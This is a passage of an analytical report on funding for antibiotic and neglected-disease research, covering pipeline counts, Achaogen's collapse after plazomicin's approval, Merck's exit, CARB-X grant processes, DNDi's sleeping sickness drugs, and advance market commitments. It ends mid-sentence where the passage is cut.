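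Small annual changes like these depend heavily on how Policy Cures Research adjusts for inflation. It first reported that funding fell by $446 million, or 10%, in 2022, but calculated that without inflation the fall would have been 3%. It used general inflation, which was 8.0% in the United States, while the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, estimated that its own costs had risen by 4.9%. A year later, with updated figures, Policy Cures Research put the 2022 fall at about $350 million.

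A fall in spending does not always mean that useful research is going undone. Funding for vaccines against bacterial pneumonia and meningitis dropped from $136 million in 2013 to less than $20 million in 2023, largely because new vaccines had reached the market and reduced the need for others. The $200 million fall in annual spending on microbicides, products such as gels and vaginal rings that protect against HIV, is more worrying. It began well before any microbicide won approval, and Impact Global Health could trace only a small part of the money to newer products that combine contraception with protection from infection.

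### Antibiotics in development

WHO regularly reviews the antibiotics in clinical trials. Its staff search trial registries, scientific publications and company reports, and an expert group then judges whether each drug is likely to work against the bacteria on WHO's priority list and whether it is innovative.

WHO has four criteria for innovation in antibiotics: a new chemical class, a new target in the bacterium, a new way of working, and no known cross-resistance with existing antibiotics. Cross-resistance means that bacteria able to survive one drug can also survive another. The last criterion matters most directly to patients, because a new antibiotic is of little use if the bacteria that survive the old ones also survive it. A new class or target makes cross-resistance less likely but does not rule it out.

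WHO counted 80 antibacterial agents in clinical trials in 2021, 97 in 2023 and 90 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes 40 non-traditional agents, such as antibodies and viruses that infect bacteria. Only 15 of the 90 qualified as innovative, up from 12 in the previous review. For ten of the 15, there was too little data to rule out cross-resistance. Five were active against at least one of the bacteria WHO considers most critical.

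Most of these drugs will fail. At the success rates used in the antibiotic example above, a candidate entering phase 1 has about a 17% chance of approval, and one entering phase 3 has about a 60% chance. Fifteen innovative drugs would therefore produce two or three approvals if all were just starting trials, and about nine if all were entering phase 3. The expected number is somewhere in between, and the approvals would be spread over a decade.

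In March 2026, Euronews (2026) reported a much gloomier figure, a 35% fall in the antibiotic pipeline over five years. The figure comes from the AMR Benchmark, in which the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, assesses how drug companies respond to antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the ability of microbes to survive drugs that once killed them. The foundation's *Thin pipeline, high stakes* (2026) specifies that the figure covers only large research-based companies, whose projects fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026.

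The 2026 edition covers 25 companies, of which seven are large research-based companies, ten are generic manufacturers and eight are small or medium-sized firms, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation. The 2021 edition had eight large research-based companies, so a change in membership may account for some of the fall. The remaining projects are highly concentrated. GSK has 30, and it is one of only three large companies still investing in the field, according to press coverage that the Foundation summarised.

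The Benchmark and the WHO reviews are compatible. WHO counts agents in human trials from any developer, and found ten more in 2025 than in 2021. The Benchmark counts projects at selected companies and includes antifungals as well as antibacterials. Since small companies develop most prospective antibiotics, the total number of drugs in trials can grow even as large companies cut projects. The Benchmark is therefore good evidence that large companies are losing interest, but weak evidence about the pipeline as a whole. The cuts still matter because small companies often rely on a larger one to pay for the final trials and the launch.

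### How much would be enough?

None of these measures shows how much research the world ought to fund. Policy Cures Research, which runs the spending survey, wrote in January 2024 that it still lacked a good measure of how much funding is "enough". The pipeline counts have the same limitation, since ninety antibiotics in trials might be too few or plenty, depending on how fast resistance spreads and how many of the drugs would work where older ones fail.

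Tuberculosis is a partial exception because governments agreed at the United Nations in 2023 to aim for $5 billion a year in research funding. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) compares this with the G-FINDER figure of $806 million for 2023, which is 16% of the target. Stop TB Partnership's *2024 TB Research Funding Trends Report Launched* (2024) gives a higher figure for the same year from a separate survey, about $1.2 billion, or 24% of the target. Some of the difference is probably because G-FINDER leaves out most research on how to deliver treatment. Both surveys find a large shortfall, but the target is a negotiated commitment and does not show whether the fifth billion dollars would do as much good as the second.

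Impact Global Health has approached the question by estimating the benefits of research on neglected diseases. Its early results suggested more than $100 of benefit for every dollar spent, and the full study, in May 2024, put the figure at $405. According to Business Quest, the study combined G-FINDER's spending data with a database of products in development. It then modelled how many deaths and how much illness the products would prevent, and most of the $405 is the monetary value of those health gains. The estimate covers products launched over the previous 20 years, their future effects, and products that do not yet exist. PATH cites 40.7 million lives saved between 2000 and 2040.

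Even a tenth of that return would justify the research. But much of the benefit depends on forecasts, on the value placed on a year of healthy life, and on whether products reach patients. For example, current plans provide for about 25 million doses of the malaria vaccine R21, but Impact Global Health considers 200 million necessary for its full effect.

The larger difficulty is that $405 is an average. Suppose funders spend $2 billion, and the first billion produces benefits worth $800 billion while the second produces $10 billion. The average return is $405 per dollar, but the second billion returns only $10 per dollar, and a third billion might return nothing. Funding is "enough" when another dollar would do no more good in research than in its best alternative use, such as buying existing medicines. Finding that point requires an estimate of how returns decline as spending grows, which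 an average does not provide. A few very successful products could also account for most of the average, so Impact Global Health is wrong to infer from average returns above 400 to 1 that even the least promising ideas will repay their cost ten times over.

Impact Global Health says funders could, in principle, work out the full cost of developing products for every unmet need, including the cost of failures. But they have about $4 billion a year and must choose which products to fund. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, are backing late-stage trials of M72, a tuberculosis vaccine, at a cost of around $500 million. In an earlier trial M72 was about 50% effective, compared with roughly 45% for the existing vaccine, BCG. Even a five-point improvement could prevent as many as two million deaths in India over 25 years, but there is about a 30% chance that M72 will work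 less well than BCG. Both funders have cut their spending on other neglected diseases over the past two years, so backing M72 also means giving up whatever that research would have found.

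## What is lost when companies leave antibiotics

Besides discouraging a company from developing another antibiotic, poor sales can break up the team that developed the last one and leave patients without an approved drug. Both happened after Achaogen, the Californian company that made plazomicin, went bankrupt.

### Achaogen's fifteen years

Achaogen was a listed company and had to publish its accounts, which Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth used to trace its funding in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*. It raised $770 million between 2004 and 2019, with 71% from investors and lenders, 26% from public grants and 3% from the Wellcome and Gates foundations. The grants came mostly from US agencies that wanted new antibiotics as a defence against biological attack. These grants paid for much of the earlier clinical work, but only investors were willing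 to pay for the launch.

Plazomicin is an aminoglycoside, part of an old family of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Achaogen's chemists made it by modifying an existing aminoglycoside to get around bacterial resistance. Their main target was CRE, a group of gut bacteria that survive carbapenems, some of the most powerful antibiotics available. In one late-stage trial, plazomicin did about as well as an established carbapenem against complicated urinary tract infections. A second trial compared it with colistin, an older drug, in patients seriously ill with CRE. Researchers screened about 2,000 people but enrolled only 39 before Achaogen stopped the trial, according to AMR.Solutions (2024), a newsletter on antibiotic development. In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin for urinary infections in adults with few or no other options, but refused to approve it for CRE.

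Plazomicin's approval came with ten conditions, including two studies in children and five years of monitoring for resistance. In 2018 Achaogen spent $103 million on research and development and $71 million on administration and sales, and sold $0.8 million worth of the drug. When the company went public in 2014, an analyst had forecast US revenues of $63 million. Achaogen's cash fell from $145 million to $31 million during 2018.

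In July 2018, the month plazomicin went on sale, Achaogen announced it would cut 80 jobs, about 28% of its workforce, to save money (Xconomy's *Achaogen Eyes Sale in Bankruptcy Auction a Year After FDA Approval*). It also dismissed sales staff and medical scientists who visited hospitals, and could then cover only 70% of the customers already buying the drug. In December its bank blocked $25 million of its remaining cash as security for a loan. In most fields a large drug company might have bought Achaogen at this point, but large companies were leaving antibiotics. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy on 15 April 2019.

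The prices that Achaogen's assets sold for, as listed by its law firm, Hogan Lovells (2020), add up to $9.5 million, or just over one cent for every dollar the company had raised. The Indian company Cipla paid $4.65 million for the rights to its drug outside China, with more to follow if the drug sold well, and Xuanzhu paid $4.5 million for the Chinese rights. Laboratory equipment brought in $225,000 and an antibody programme $125,000. The figure usually given is $16 million, which Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reported in June 2019. That total included a deal for the Chinese rights, and Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Achaogen Sells China Assets to Xuanzhu for $4.5 Million* (2019) reported that a licensing deal for China later fell through.

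The new owners had almost no research costs to recover, but they didn't make plazomicin widely available either. Cipla withdrew its European application in 2020 because it saw no commercial prospects. The company that bought the Chinese rights had predicted sales of $313 million for 2022, but it resold the rights that year. By early 2024, American hospitals could order plazomicin only through specialist distributors, and patients in other countries could get it only by individual request.

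The cost of keeping an antibiotic on sale helps explain this. In AMR.Solutions, John Rex and Kevin Outterson put it at about $350 million over the first ten years, mainly for manufacturing, safety monitoring and further studies regulators require. That is $35 million a year, and half of recent antibiotics have earned less than half that. At that cost, many new antibiotics would lose money even if their development had been free. However, the estimate draws on Achaogen's experience, and a large company with its own factories and sales force would probably spend less. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Rex works for an antifungal developer and Outterson runs CARB-X, which funds early antibiotic research.

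Some critics think the market judged plazomicin correctly, because Achaogen had not shown that the drug worked better than existing ones and doctors had to monitor patients' blood levels because of its toxicity. But American hospitals were slow to adopt other new antibiotics too. One study found that they used three newer CRE drugs in only 35% of the cases where researchers would have expected them. Achaogen also had little chance of proving that plazomicin was better against CRE, because it could not find enough patients. Reserve antibiotics ought to be ready before resistant infections become common, but it is hardest to recruit enough patients for a trial while those infections are still rare.

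### Which large companies left

Bayer had dismantled its in-house antibiotic research by 2002, and Eli Lilly, Aventis and Bristol Myers Squibb made similar cuts, according to Wells and colleagues' history of the "empty pipeline". *Leaving the Lab* (AMR Industry Alliance, 2024) describes later departures. AstraZeneca announced in 2014 that it would close its research unit in Bangalore, Novartis dropped antibiotic development in 2018, and Johnson & Johnson has more recently cut back its work.

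In 2014, while other companies were leaving antibiotics, Merck agreed to pay $9.5 billion for Cubist, the maker of daptomycin. After the takeover, all 120 of Cubist's scientists lost their jobs. By 2026 Merck had two projects in clinical development, both for the same pneumococcal vaccine, and no antibacterial medicine. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that Merck's pipeline had shrunk by 85% since the previous edition, which implies a fall from about 13 projects to two. That would be about a third of the decline the Foundation found across large companies.

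Some of Merck's decline may be due to missing information. The company declined to submit data for the 2026 edition, so the Foundation relied on public sources. Its table lists no Merck projects in discovery, but Merck (2024) reported that its scientists were still doing early research on antibiotics, including darobactin, a compound active against Gram-negative bacteria.

New antibiotics still reach the market, some from large companies. In June 2026 GSK won US approval for Utebzi, an oral drug for complicated urinary tract infections (ARY News' *Utebzi* (2026)). A few weeks earlier the FDA had approved Zaynich, a combination that did better than a carbapenem in its main trial, according to Medical Daily's *A New Antibiotic That Defeats Superbugs Just Received FDA Approval* (2026). But about 75% of antibiotics in late-stage development now come from small and medium-sized companies.

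### Merck withdraws Recarbrio

In September 2026 Merck announced that it would stop making and selling Recarbrio for the US market. Recarbrio combines an older carbapenem with relebactam, a compound that blocks enzymes some bacteria use to destroy the antibiotic. The FDA approved it in 2019 for adults with complicated urinary or abdominal infections and no alternative treatment, then extended the approval to hospital-acquired pneumonia in 2020 and to children in 2025. Merck said the decision came from a review of its products and had nothing to do with safety or quality (CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*). The drug remains authorised in Europe, where regulators extended its use to children from birth in January 2026 (G-BA (2026)).

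Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of the Los Angeles General Medical Center, was not surprised. He had doubted the drug's value before its approval because it differed too little from several others, and he told CIDRAP that it "was never going to be used". Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, an investor in antibiotic developers, blames the market, where he believes reserve antibiotics earn too little for even large companies to sustain them. Merck helped to found the fund and committed $100 million to it.

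The infectious disease doctor Amesh Adalja called the gap that Recarbrio leaves "immediate but narrow". Three other drugs treat the type of CRE that relebactam was designed to overcome. The loss matters more for highly resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another dangerous hospital bacterium, because doctors have few preferred drugs for it.

Spellberg is probably right about why Recarbrio in particular sold poorly, but a better drug would have faced the same small market. A 2019 estimate put the US market for new CRE antibiotics at $289 million a year. If Recarbrio and the three alternatives shared that equally, each would earn about $72 million. A company relying on these sales would need more than four-fifths of the US market to reach the $241 million a year at which the earlier example breaks even.

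Merck had sales of $64 billion in 2024 and could have kept Recarbrio on the market at a loss. Its withdrawal of the drug is evidence that it did not consider this worthwhile. Skinner's conclusion that large companies "cannot" sustain such drugs is therefore too strong.

Antibiotics may be harder to provide for children than for adults. Merck had done the studies needed to treat children weighing as little as two kilograms. Skinner cites a 2025 study in which small and medium-sized companies had completed only 10% of the paediatric studies that regulators required after approval, and none had won approval for use in children. Euronews reported that the AMR Benchmark found just five paediatric drugs in development.

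### Counting the researchers who remain

The best-known estimate of lost expertise is in *Leaving the Lab*, published by the AMR Industry Alliance, which represents 77 companies and ten trade associations. *Leaving the Lab* estimates that about 3,000 people worldwide work on new antimicrobials, compared with "as many as 46,000" on cancer and 5,000 on HIV/AIDS. The Alliance benefits from an alarming figure because it wants governments to spend more on grants and rewards for antibiotics, but it published its method in enough detail for others to check.

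Its researchers counted the people who wrote clinical trial papers and added an allowance for inventors named on patents. They repeated the count using only authors with at least three papers. For antimicrobials, they made a third estimate, multiplying the number of registered research projects by a team size of one to ten people.

| Estimate | Antimicrobials | Cancer | HIV/AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
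| All authors, plus patents | 2,014–3,546 | 15,822–49,311 | 3,029–5,994 |
| Authors with three or more papers, plus patents | 821–2,353 | 9,697–43,186 | 1,783–4,748 |
| Research projects × team size | 818–8,278 | – | – |
| Average range | 1,218–4,726 | 12,760–46,249 | 2,406–5,371 |
| Midpoint of the average range | about 3,000 | about 29,500 | about 3,900 |

The headline compares the midpoint for antimicrobials with the top of the range for the other two fields, which exaggerates the gap. But the Alliance made a third estimate only for antimicrobials, which narrows the gap, so the two inconsistencies largely cancel out. Using the same two methods for every field and comparing midpoints gives about 2,200 researchers for antimicrobials, 29,500 for cancer and 3,900 for HIV/AIDS. Cancer then has 13 times as many researchers as antimicrobials, close to the 15 times in the headline.

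The Alliance found that the number of authors fell from 3,599 in 1995 to 1,827 in 2020, but it searched only for papers reporting clinical trials. Many of their authors are likely to be hospital doctors, and a chemist who spent a career designing antibiotics might never appear. The figures are good evidence that clinical research on antimicrobials shrank by about half, but they are a poor measure of how many discovery scientists left.

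The Alliance also used LinkedIn profiles to follow the careers of 152 people from six small antimicrobial companies that had run into financial trouble. Only 38 (25%) took their next job in the same field. The report says just 10% remained by the second job change, but its diagram shows only 59 people making a second move, so this figure seems to leave out anyone who stayed in their first new antimicrobial job. The 25% figure is more reliable, though the report doesn't compare it with people who left struggling companies in other fields.

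Concern about lost expertise is not confined to industry. GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, also warns that experts are leaving the field or retiring.

### What stays on paper and what leaves with people

Compounds and published results can outlast the companies that produced them. In 1978, while working on farm chemicals, DuPont made a new class of compounds, the oxazolidinones, and found by accident that they killed bacteria. It gave up on them in the late 1980s because they were toxic. Upjohn returned to the class in the 1990s and produced linezolid, which had sales of $1.1 billion in 2008. Eli Lilly discovered another antibiotic, daptomycin, in 1984 and abandoned it as too toxic. Cubist later made it usable by changing how doctors dosed it, with help from former Lilly scientists.

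The scientists' help mattered because a team's knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. To attack Gram-negative bacteria, for example, chemists have to get a molecule through the outer membrane without making it poisonous to the patient. A paper can describe the compound that worked, but the people who made it also remember the changes that failed, many of which nobody published.

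Trial design depends on experience in the same way. A public registry shows that Achaogen's CRE trial enrolled 39 patients. The people who ran the trial would know much more about which hospitals had suitable patients and which entry rules excluded most of the 2,000 people they screened. A competitor could learn a good deal from them, as long as they still worked on antibiotics.

Experience of taking an antibiotic from the first compound to the market may be especially hard to replace. Keith Williams, a former project director at AstraZeneca, observed in 2009 that small companies were taking over work that larger ones had dropped, but that the field was losing this experience. This is plausible, but it is one insider's judgement, and it does not show how much more often inexperienced teams fail.

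The evidence on how long rebuilding would take is also indirect. Daptomycin took 19 years to go from discovery to a US licence. Achaogen took 14 years to go from its first funding round to approval, even though it started from a known family of drugs. At that pace, a company founded in 2027 would have its first approved antibiotic in 2041. Large companies could move faster because they already have laboratories and trial staff, but participants at a March 2026 meeting thought they would be difficult to bring back without a credible and lasting business case (Access to Medicine Foundation (2026)).

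### Have small companies and universities filled the gap?

Small companies have taken over much of the research. They helped develop 11 of the 17 antibacterial drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, and small European companies said in a survey that they could take an antibiotic through phase 2 for less than a large company would spend.

Small companies have been much less successful after approval. A large company can cover the losses of a launch with profits from its other products, while a small one has to keep raising money. Wells and colleagues note in the Achaogen study that most small companies that won US approval for an antibiotic after 2010 went bankrupt or lost money for their investors. Iterum Therapeutics announced in spring 2026 that it would wind down, seven months after launching a new oral antibiotic. Skinner gives this example in CIDRAP's *We must address the market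 challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*, and adds that antibacterial companies received only about $150 million of the $26 billion that venture investors put into biotechnology in 2024.

Universities can do early research and train scientists, and they have public money for it. The US National Institutes of Health spent $686 million on antimicrobial resistance in 2022, compared with almost $3 billion on HIV/AIDS. But universities don't usually manufacture drugs, supply hospitals or carry out the years of follow-up that regulators require. Their hospitals also need infectious disease specialists to run trials, and 44% of US training posts in the specialty went unfilled in 2022.

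Small companies therefore hold much of the remaining expertise, and many of them could fail before they finish developing a drug. In a 2023 survey by the BEAM Alliance, which represents small European developers, 54% of members lacked the money to operate for another year, and a third had less than €200,000 in cash.

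## Grants and non-profit drug developers

Many of the small companies that develop antibiotics could not continue without grants. *Beyond resistance* (Slovenski, Alonso Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 211 antibiotic developers and found that the most common model was a small or medium-sized company with public or philanthropic support. Funders must choose which projects to support and when to stop paying. For diseases such as sleeping sickness, where sales would be tiny even for a subsidised company, donors also support product development partnerships, which are non-profit bodies that manage drug development themselves, using public, philanthropic and company resources.

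### One award, from call to exit

CARB-X is a non-profit partnership at Boston University that has funded early antibacterial research since 2016. It supports a drug from when chemists start improving a first active compound to the end of the first trial in people. It also funds the development of vaccines and diagnostic tests.

CARB-X begins each round with a call listing the products it wants. The call that closed on 23 November 2026 covered drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, new chemistry for well-studied bacterial targets, and ways to prevent or diagnose sepsis in newborns, according to AMR.Solutions' *CARB-X 2nd 2026 application call* (2026).

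Applicants first send a description of about 1,000 words, without confidential information. CARB-X staff check it against minimum criteria and a target product profile, which specifies the properties the product must have. Those who pass submit a full proposal with data, a budget and milestones. Outside experts score it on the medical need, how well the product would meet that need, its scientific, clinical and commercial feasibility, and the team. Applicants who do well give the same experts a 15-minute presentation and answer questions for half an hour. An investment committee then decides whether to negotiate a contract. CARB-X (2025) scheduled just over six months for this process in the round that opened in December 2025. By then, 1,807 initial applications had led to 118 projects, or about one in fifteen.

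Under CARB-X's *Portfolio Company Agreement* (2025), the company pays project costs first and claims them back each month, with supporting accounts. Overheads may not exceed 15% of the project's direct costs. The company must also pay part of the budget itself. Guidance from CARB-X (2018) set this share at 30%, while CARB-X (2024) set it at 15% for non-profit applicants.

CARB-X commits money for one stage at a time. To get funding for the next stage, a project needs a recommendation from a milestone review board and approval from the investment committee, as CARB-X's *Entering Portfolio* explains. Specific Diagnostics (2019), which was developing a test to show which antibiotics work against a patient's blood infection, announced that CARB-X had raised its award from $3.4 million to $5.1 million because the company had met its milestones. CARB-X can also end a contract with thirty days'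 notice, but must then pay the allowable costs of closing the project down.

A company funded by CARB-X keeps the patents on what it invents. The US government, CARB-X's largest government donor, receives a licence to use the inventions, and can require the company to license them to others if the company fails to develop them or to meet health needs. Every funded developer must also write a plan for using the product responsibly and for providing access to it, including in poorer countries. CARB-X does not negotiate these terms. But a plan is of little use if the company cannot afford to register and supply the drug. Slovenski and colleagues conclude that public support for small companies has so far secured research without ensuring access.

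According to CARB-X's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Swiss company Debiopharm has received $19 million since 2017 for Debio 1453, an antibiotic against drug-resistant gonorrhoea. In 2025 Debiopharm began the drug's first trial in people and signed a memorandum of understanding with GARDP, the non-profit antibiotic developer, to take it to approval and make it available worldwide. Debiopharm's other CARB-X project, a drug for hospital-acquired pneumonia, did not get as far, and CARB-X no longer funds it.

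### What CARB-X has achieved

By the end of 2025 CARB-X had awarded $613.6 million to developers. Pending awards, technical experts and administration brought the total to about $731 million. The portfolio list that CARB-X (2026) published at the end of June 2026 allows a count of what became of the projects:

| Type of product | Active | Graduated | Formerly funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
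| Treatments | 14 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| Vaccines and other preventives | 17 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| Diagnostics | 13 | 7 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 44 | 19 | 60 | 123 |

Of the 53 treatment projects that are no longer active, nine graduated. The list does not give reasons for the other 44. Some drugs presumably failed in the laboratory, but two of the 44 projects belonged to Achaogen, a company that itself failed.

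In July 2026 CARB-X (2026) reported that 28 projects had reached or completed clinical trials and that three products, all diagnostics, were on the market. Sulopenem, an antibiotic that graduated from CARB-X's portfolio, has also gone on sale, but its maker, Iterum, has since announced that it will wind down.

These totals do not show how many projects would have advanced without CARB-X. Conti and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 evaluation that compared funded projects with unfunded ones of similar quality. AMR.Solutions reports that CARB-X support was associated with 4.68 times the odds of advancing in clinical development. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio of the chances is smaller than 4.68. If 20% of the unfunded projects had advanced, their odds would have been 0.25. The funded projects' odds would then have been 1.17,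 or a 54% chance. That would make a funded project 2.7 times as likely to advance, not the "five times" in the headline of CARB-X's press release.

This is still a large effect and good evidence that the money and advice move projects forward. But CARB-X pays for the work that takes a drug into its first trial, so one would expect more of its projects to reach that stage. The evaluation found no statistically significant effect on whether the companies stayed in business.

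### Who pays for the later stages

Other funders take over as a drug advances. Piddock, Alimi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing global antibiotic research, development and access*, broke down the public and philanthropic money for antibacterial drugs between January 2017 and June 2024:

| Funder | Stage it mainly supports | Form of support | Share of funding before human trials | Share of funding for clinical development |
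|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARB-X | First compounds to phase 1 | Grants with a cost share | 23.1% | 2.3% |
| GARDP | Clinical trials and access | Runs and finances projects with partners | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| BARDA | Clinical trials and work after approval | US government awards | 1.7% | 58.7% |
| AMR Action Fund | Phases 2 and 3 | Investment in companies | – | – |

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is the US agency that prepares medicines for health emergencies, including biological attacks. Since 2010, it has put more than $2.7 billion into over 190 antimicrobial products, and six new antibiotics and ten diagnostics have won US clearance.

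GARDP, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, focuses on drugs and patients that companies neglect. Its best-known project is zoliflodacin, a new oral treatment for gonorrhoea that came from the small company Entasis. GARDP sponsored and led the final trial, with about 1,000 patients in five countries, and handled much of the remaining development. It expected to spend a total of about €80 million. GARDP's *Annual Report 2025* describes the drug's US approval that year as proof that its model works.

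The AMR Action Fund is an investor, although it does some of the same work as a grant-maker. Drug companies, foundations and the European Investment Bank committed about $1 billion to it in 2020 to bring two to four new antimicrobials to approval by 2030. Because the fund buys stakes in companies, it needs them to gain value, so it looks for drugs likely to qualify for future pull incentives. Its returns depend partly on governments introducing those incentives.

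The usual estimate is that push funding for antibiotics falls short by $250 million to $400 million a year worldwide. *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation*, by Goh, McEnany and colleagues, repeated this figure in September 2025, but a 2023 European Commission study cited by CARB-X had already described it as a matter of "relative consensus". Kevin Outterson, who co-wrote the 2025 article, runs CARB-X, which would be an obvious recipient of the extra money. Piddock and colleagues tracked $1.93 billion in funding over seven and a half years, or about $260 million a year, so closing the gap would mean roughly doubling that amount, or more.

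### DNDi and the sleeping sickness drugs

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) plays the same role for diseases of the poor as GARDP does for antibiotics. MSF and several public research institutions founded it in 2003. It later helped create GARDP, with €2 million in seed funding, according to *Institutional profile*, an article on antibiotic discovery. DNDi raises money, chooses projects and coordinates the companies, universities and health ministries that carry them out. It has no factories and does little laboratory work of its own.

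DNDi's first entirely new drug for sleeping sickness was fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had worked on and dropped in the 1980s. DNDi and its partners came across it in 2005 while testing old compounds of the same chemical family against the parasite. DNDi then organised the animal studies and the trials, while Sanofi, Hoechst's successor, handled manufacturing and registration.

Fexinidazole is a ten-day course of tablets. The main trial, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, compared it with the combination of nifurtimox and eflornithine in 394 patients with late-stage disease. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91% of patients on fexinidazole and 98% of those on the combination. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 13 percentage points, because tablets would spare patients the infusions and could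 reach people far from a hospital. This trade was reasonable for most patients, but the gap was wider among the most severely ill. The European regulator gave a favourable opinion in November 2018, the Congo registered the drug the following month, and the FDA approved it in 2021.

Acoziborole is simpler still, since patients take it only once. DNDi and its partners developed it from a family of boron compounds at the US company Anacor, which they adapted to reach the brain. In a trial of 208 patients in the Congo and Guinea, treatment succeeded in 95% of the 167 with late-stage disease and in all 41 with earlier disease. Every patient received acoziborole, so the evidence that it works as well as older drugs comes from comparison with past results. A randomised trial would have been more convincing but harder to run, because few people still catch the disease. The Congo, which has most of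 the remaining cases, registered acoziborole in June 2026.

DNDi estimates that it can develop a new drug for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failed projects. Sertkaya and colleagues put the industry average, also including failures, at $516 million before the cost of capital and $879 million after it. DNDi has no investors and does not count the cost of capital, so $516 million is the fairer comparison.

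Even then the two figures measure different things. DNDi's estimate excludes much of what companies contribute without charge, such as staff time, compounds and manufacturing knowledge. Starting from an abandoned compound also saves early research. The main fexinidazole and acoziborole trials enrolled 394 and 208 people, compared with 630 in an average phase 3 trial. Drugs against infections are also cheaper than average to develop, at $379 million including failures and the cost of capital. In the Sertkaya averages, the cost of capital adds about 70%. The same increase would take DNDi's range to roughly €100 million to €325 million, the top of which is not far below the $379 million for infection drugs. DNDi probably does develop drugs more cheaply than a company would, but by much less than a comparison with $879 million suggests.

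### Choosing projects and knowing when to stop

Economists' standard objection to grants is that the recipient knows more than the funder. Applicants know which of their experiments went badly and may not mention them. Once funded, they also have reasons to continue a weak project, because stopping would end their income and someone else pays most of the cost of continuing. A pull incentive largely avoids this problem, since a developer that expects to fail has no reason to keep spending its own money.

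Antibiotic developers are strongly tempted to continue developing a product, because abandoning it can mean closing the company. According to CARB-X, almost half of its applications come from companies with fewer than ten employees, and applicants typically have a single product or a small portfolio. More than a third of the companies that applied between 2016 and 2019 no longer exist.

The main defence is for funder and developer to agree, before the work starts, on milestones, the results that will decide whether it continues. CARB-X tells applicants that a promise of "improved tolerability" is too vague, because almost any result could satisfy it. It wants them to name the problem, for example that the compound interferes with a protein that controls the heartbeat, and to set a number that the improved version must reach. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

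Paying in stages also limits the funder's losses. In the earlier antibiotic example, discovery and preclinical work cost $14.7 million, phase 1 cost $10.1 million, and 36.7% of candidates passed the first stage. A funder that paid the full $24.8 million at the start would risk paying for a phase 1 trial of a drug that should not have advanced that far. If it released the second payment only for candidates that passed, it would spend an average of $18.4 million per project, about a quarter less. The saving depends on choosing a milestone that separates the candidates that should advance from those that should not.

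A funder with many projects finds it easier to stop one. CARB-X estimates that about 200 preclinical projects are needed to produce six high-impact drugs, a success rate of 3%. If projects succeeded or failed independently, a funder with one project would have a 97% chance of no successes, while a funder with 100 would have a 95% chance of at least one. The larger funder can treat each failure as routine, and its staff do not lose their jobs when a project ends. Failures are not actually independent, because many projects pursue similar targets or depend on the same investors.

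Cost sharing should help too, since applicants who doubt their own drug will be less willing to put money into it. But small companies with good ideas and no cash can't pay a large share, and funders learn little about what applicants believe if the share is small.

Even with these measures, the funder knows less than the developer. The experts judge data that the applicant supplies, and strict rules can end good projects as well as bad ones. Companies have abandoned drugs that later proved valuable, including daptomycin and fexinidazole. The 60 projects that CARB-X formerly funded are evidence that it doesn't keep paying indefinitely, but outsiders can't tell how many it stopped too early or too late without knowing why each one ended.

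### After the grant ends

Grants can help get a drug approved, but the developer then needs customers. Piddock and colleagues list six antibiotic companies, including Achaogen, that went bankrupt, closed or sold themselves in distress between 2019 and 2023. Investors lost about $2.45 billion, even though five of the six companies had together received at least $676 million in US government grants.

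More push funding would not have changed what those companies earned. The Stop Superbugs Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would have a National Institutes of Health research network help run antibiotic trials and recruit patients faster, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. That might have helped Achaogen find patients for its CRE trial, but it would not have increased sales of plazomicin. The PASTEUR Act, which would pay companies for access to new antibiotics, has been before Congress since 2020 without passing.

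Sanofi donates fexinidazole, a sleeping sickness drug, through WHO, so nobody has to make a profit from it. Sanofi can afford this because there are so few patients, but the supply depends on one company's goodwill, as eflornithine's did after 2001.

Research funding also depends on a small number of donors. BARDA provided well over half of the funding for clinical-stage work that Piddock and colleagues tracked, and the National Institutes of Health and CARB-X together provided almost two-thirds of the funding for earlier-stage work. The REPAIR Impact Fund, an early-stage investor that the Danish company Novo Holdings set up in 2018, has paused investments in new companies. CARB-X pools contributions from several donors, partly so that projects can continue if one of them pauses funding. It is less exposed to such a pause now that Italy, Japan and the European Commission are among its donors.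 However, the US government is still its largest government contributor, and CARB-X's contract allows it to end a company's award if one of its funders withdraws.

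## Promising to buy: advance market commitments

A grant can fund a product through approval, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy it. In an advance market commitment (AMC), donors make a binding promise, before the product is ready, to subsidise purchases of any product that meets a set specification, up to a fixed total. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against malaria and other diseases of poor countries. Donors first tried it with a $1.5 billion fund for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading bacterial cause of severe pneumonia. This vaccine was much closer to completion than those Kremer and Glennerster had in mind. It reached poor countries unusually fast, but there is little sign that the commitment sped up research.

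### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company can make a vaccine for $1 a dose, and building the factory adds $2 a dose, so the company needs $3 a dose to break even. After it has built the factory, it cannot get that money back, and it would rather sell at $1.50 than not sell at all. An aid agency that buys for dozens of countries can therefore bargain the price down towards $1. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it discourages spending on research in the same way. A patent offers limited protection because it keeps out rival sellers but does not weaken a dominant buyer.

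Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, turned this argument into a model. A donor buys vaccine from a single company for a country that cannot pay. The main quantities are:

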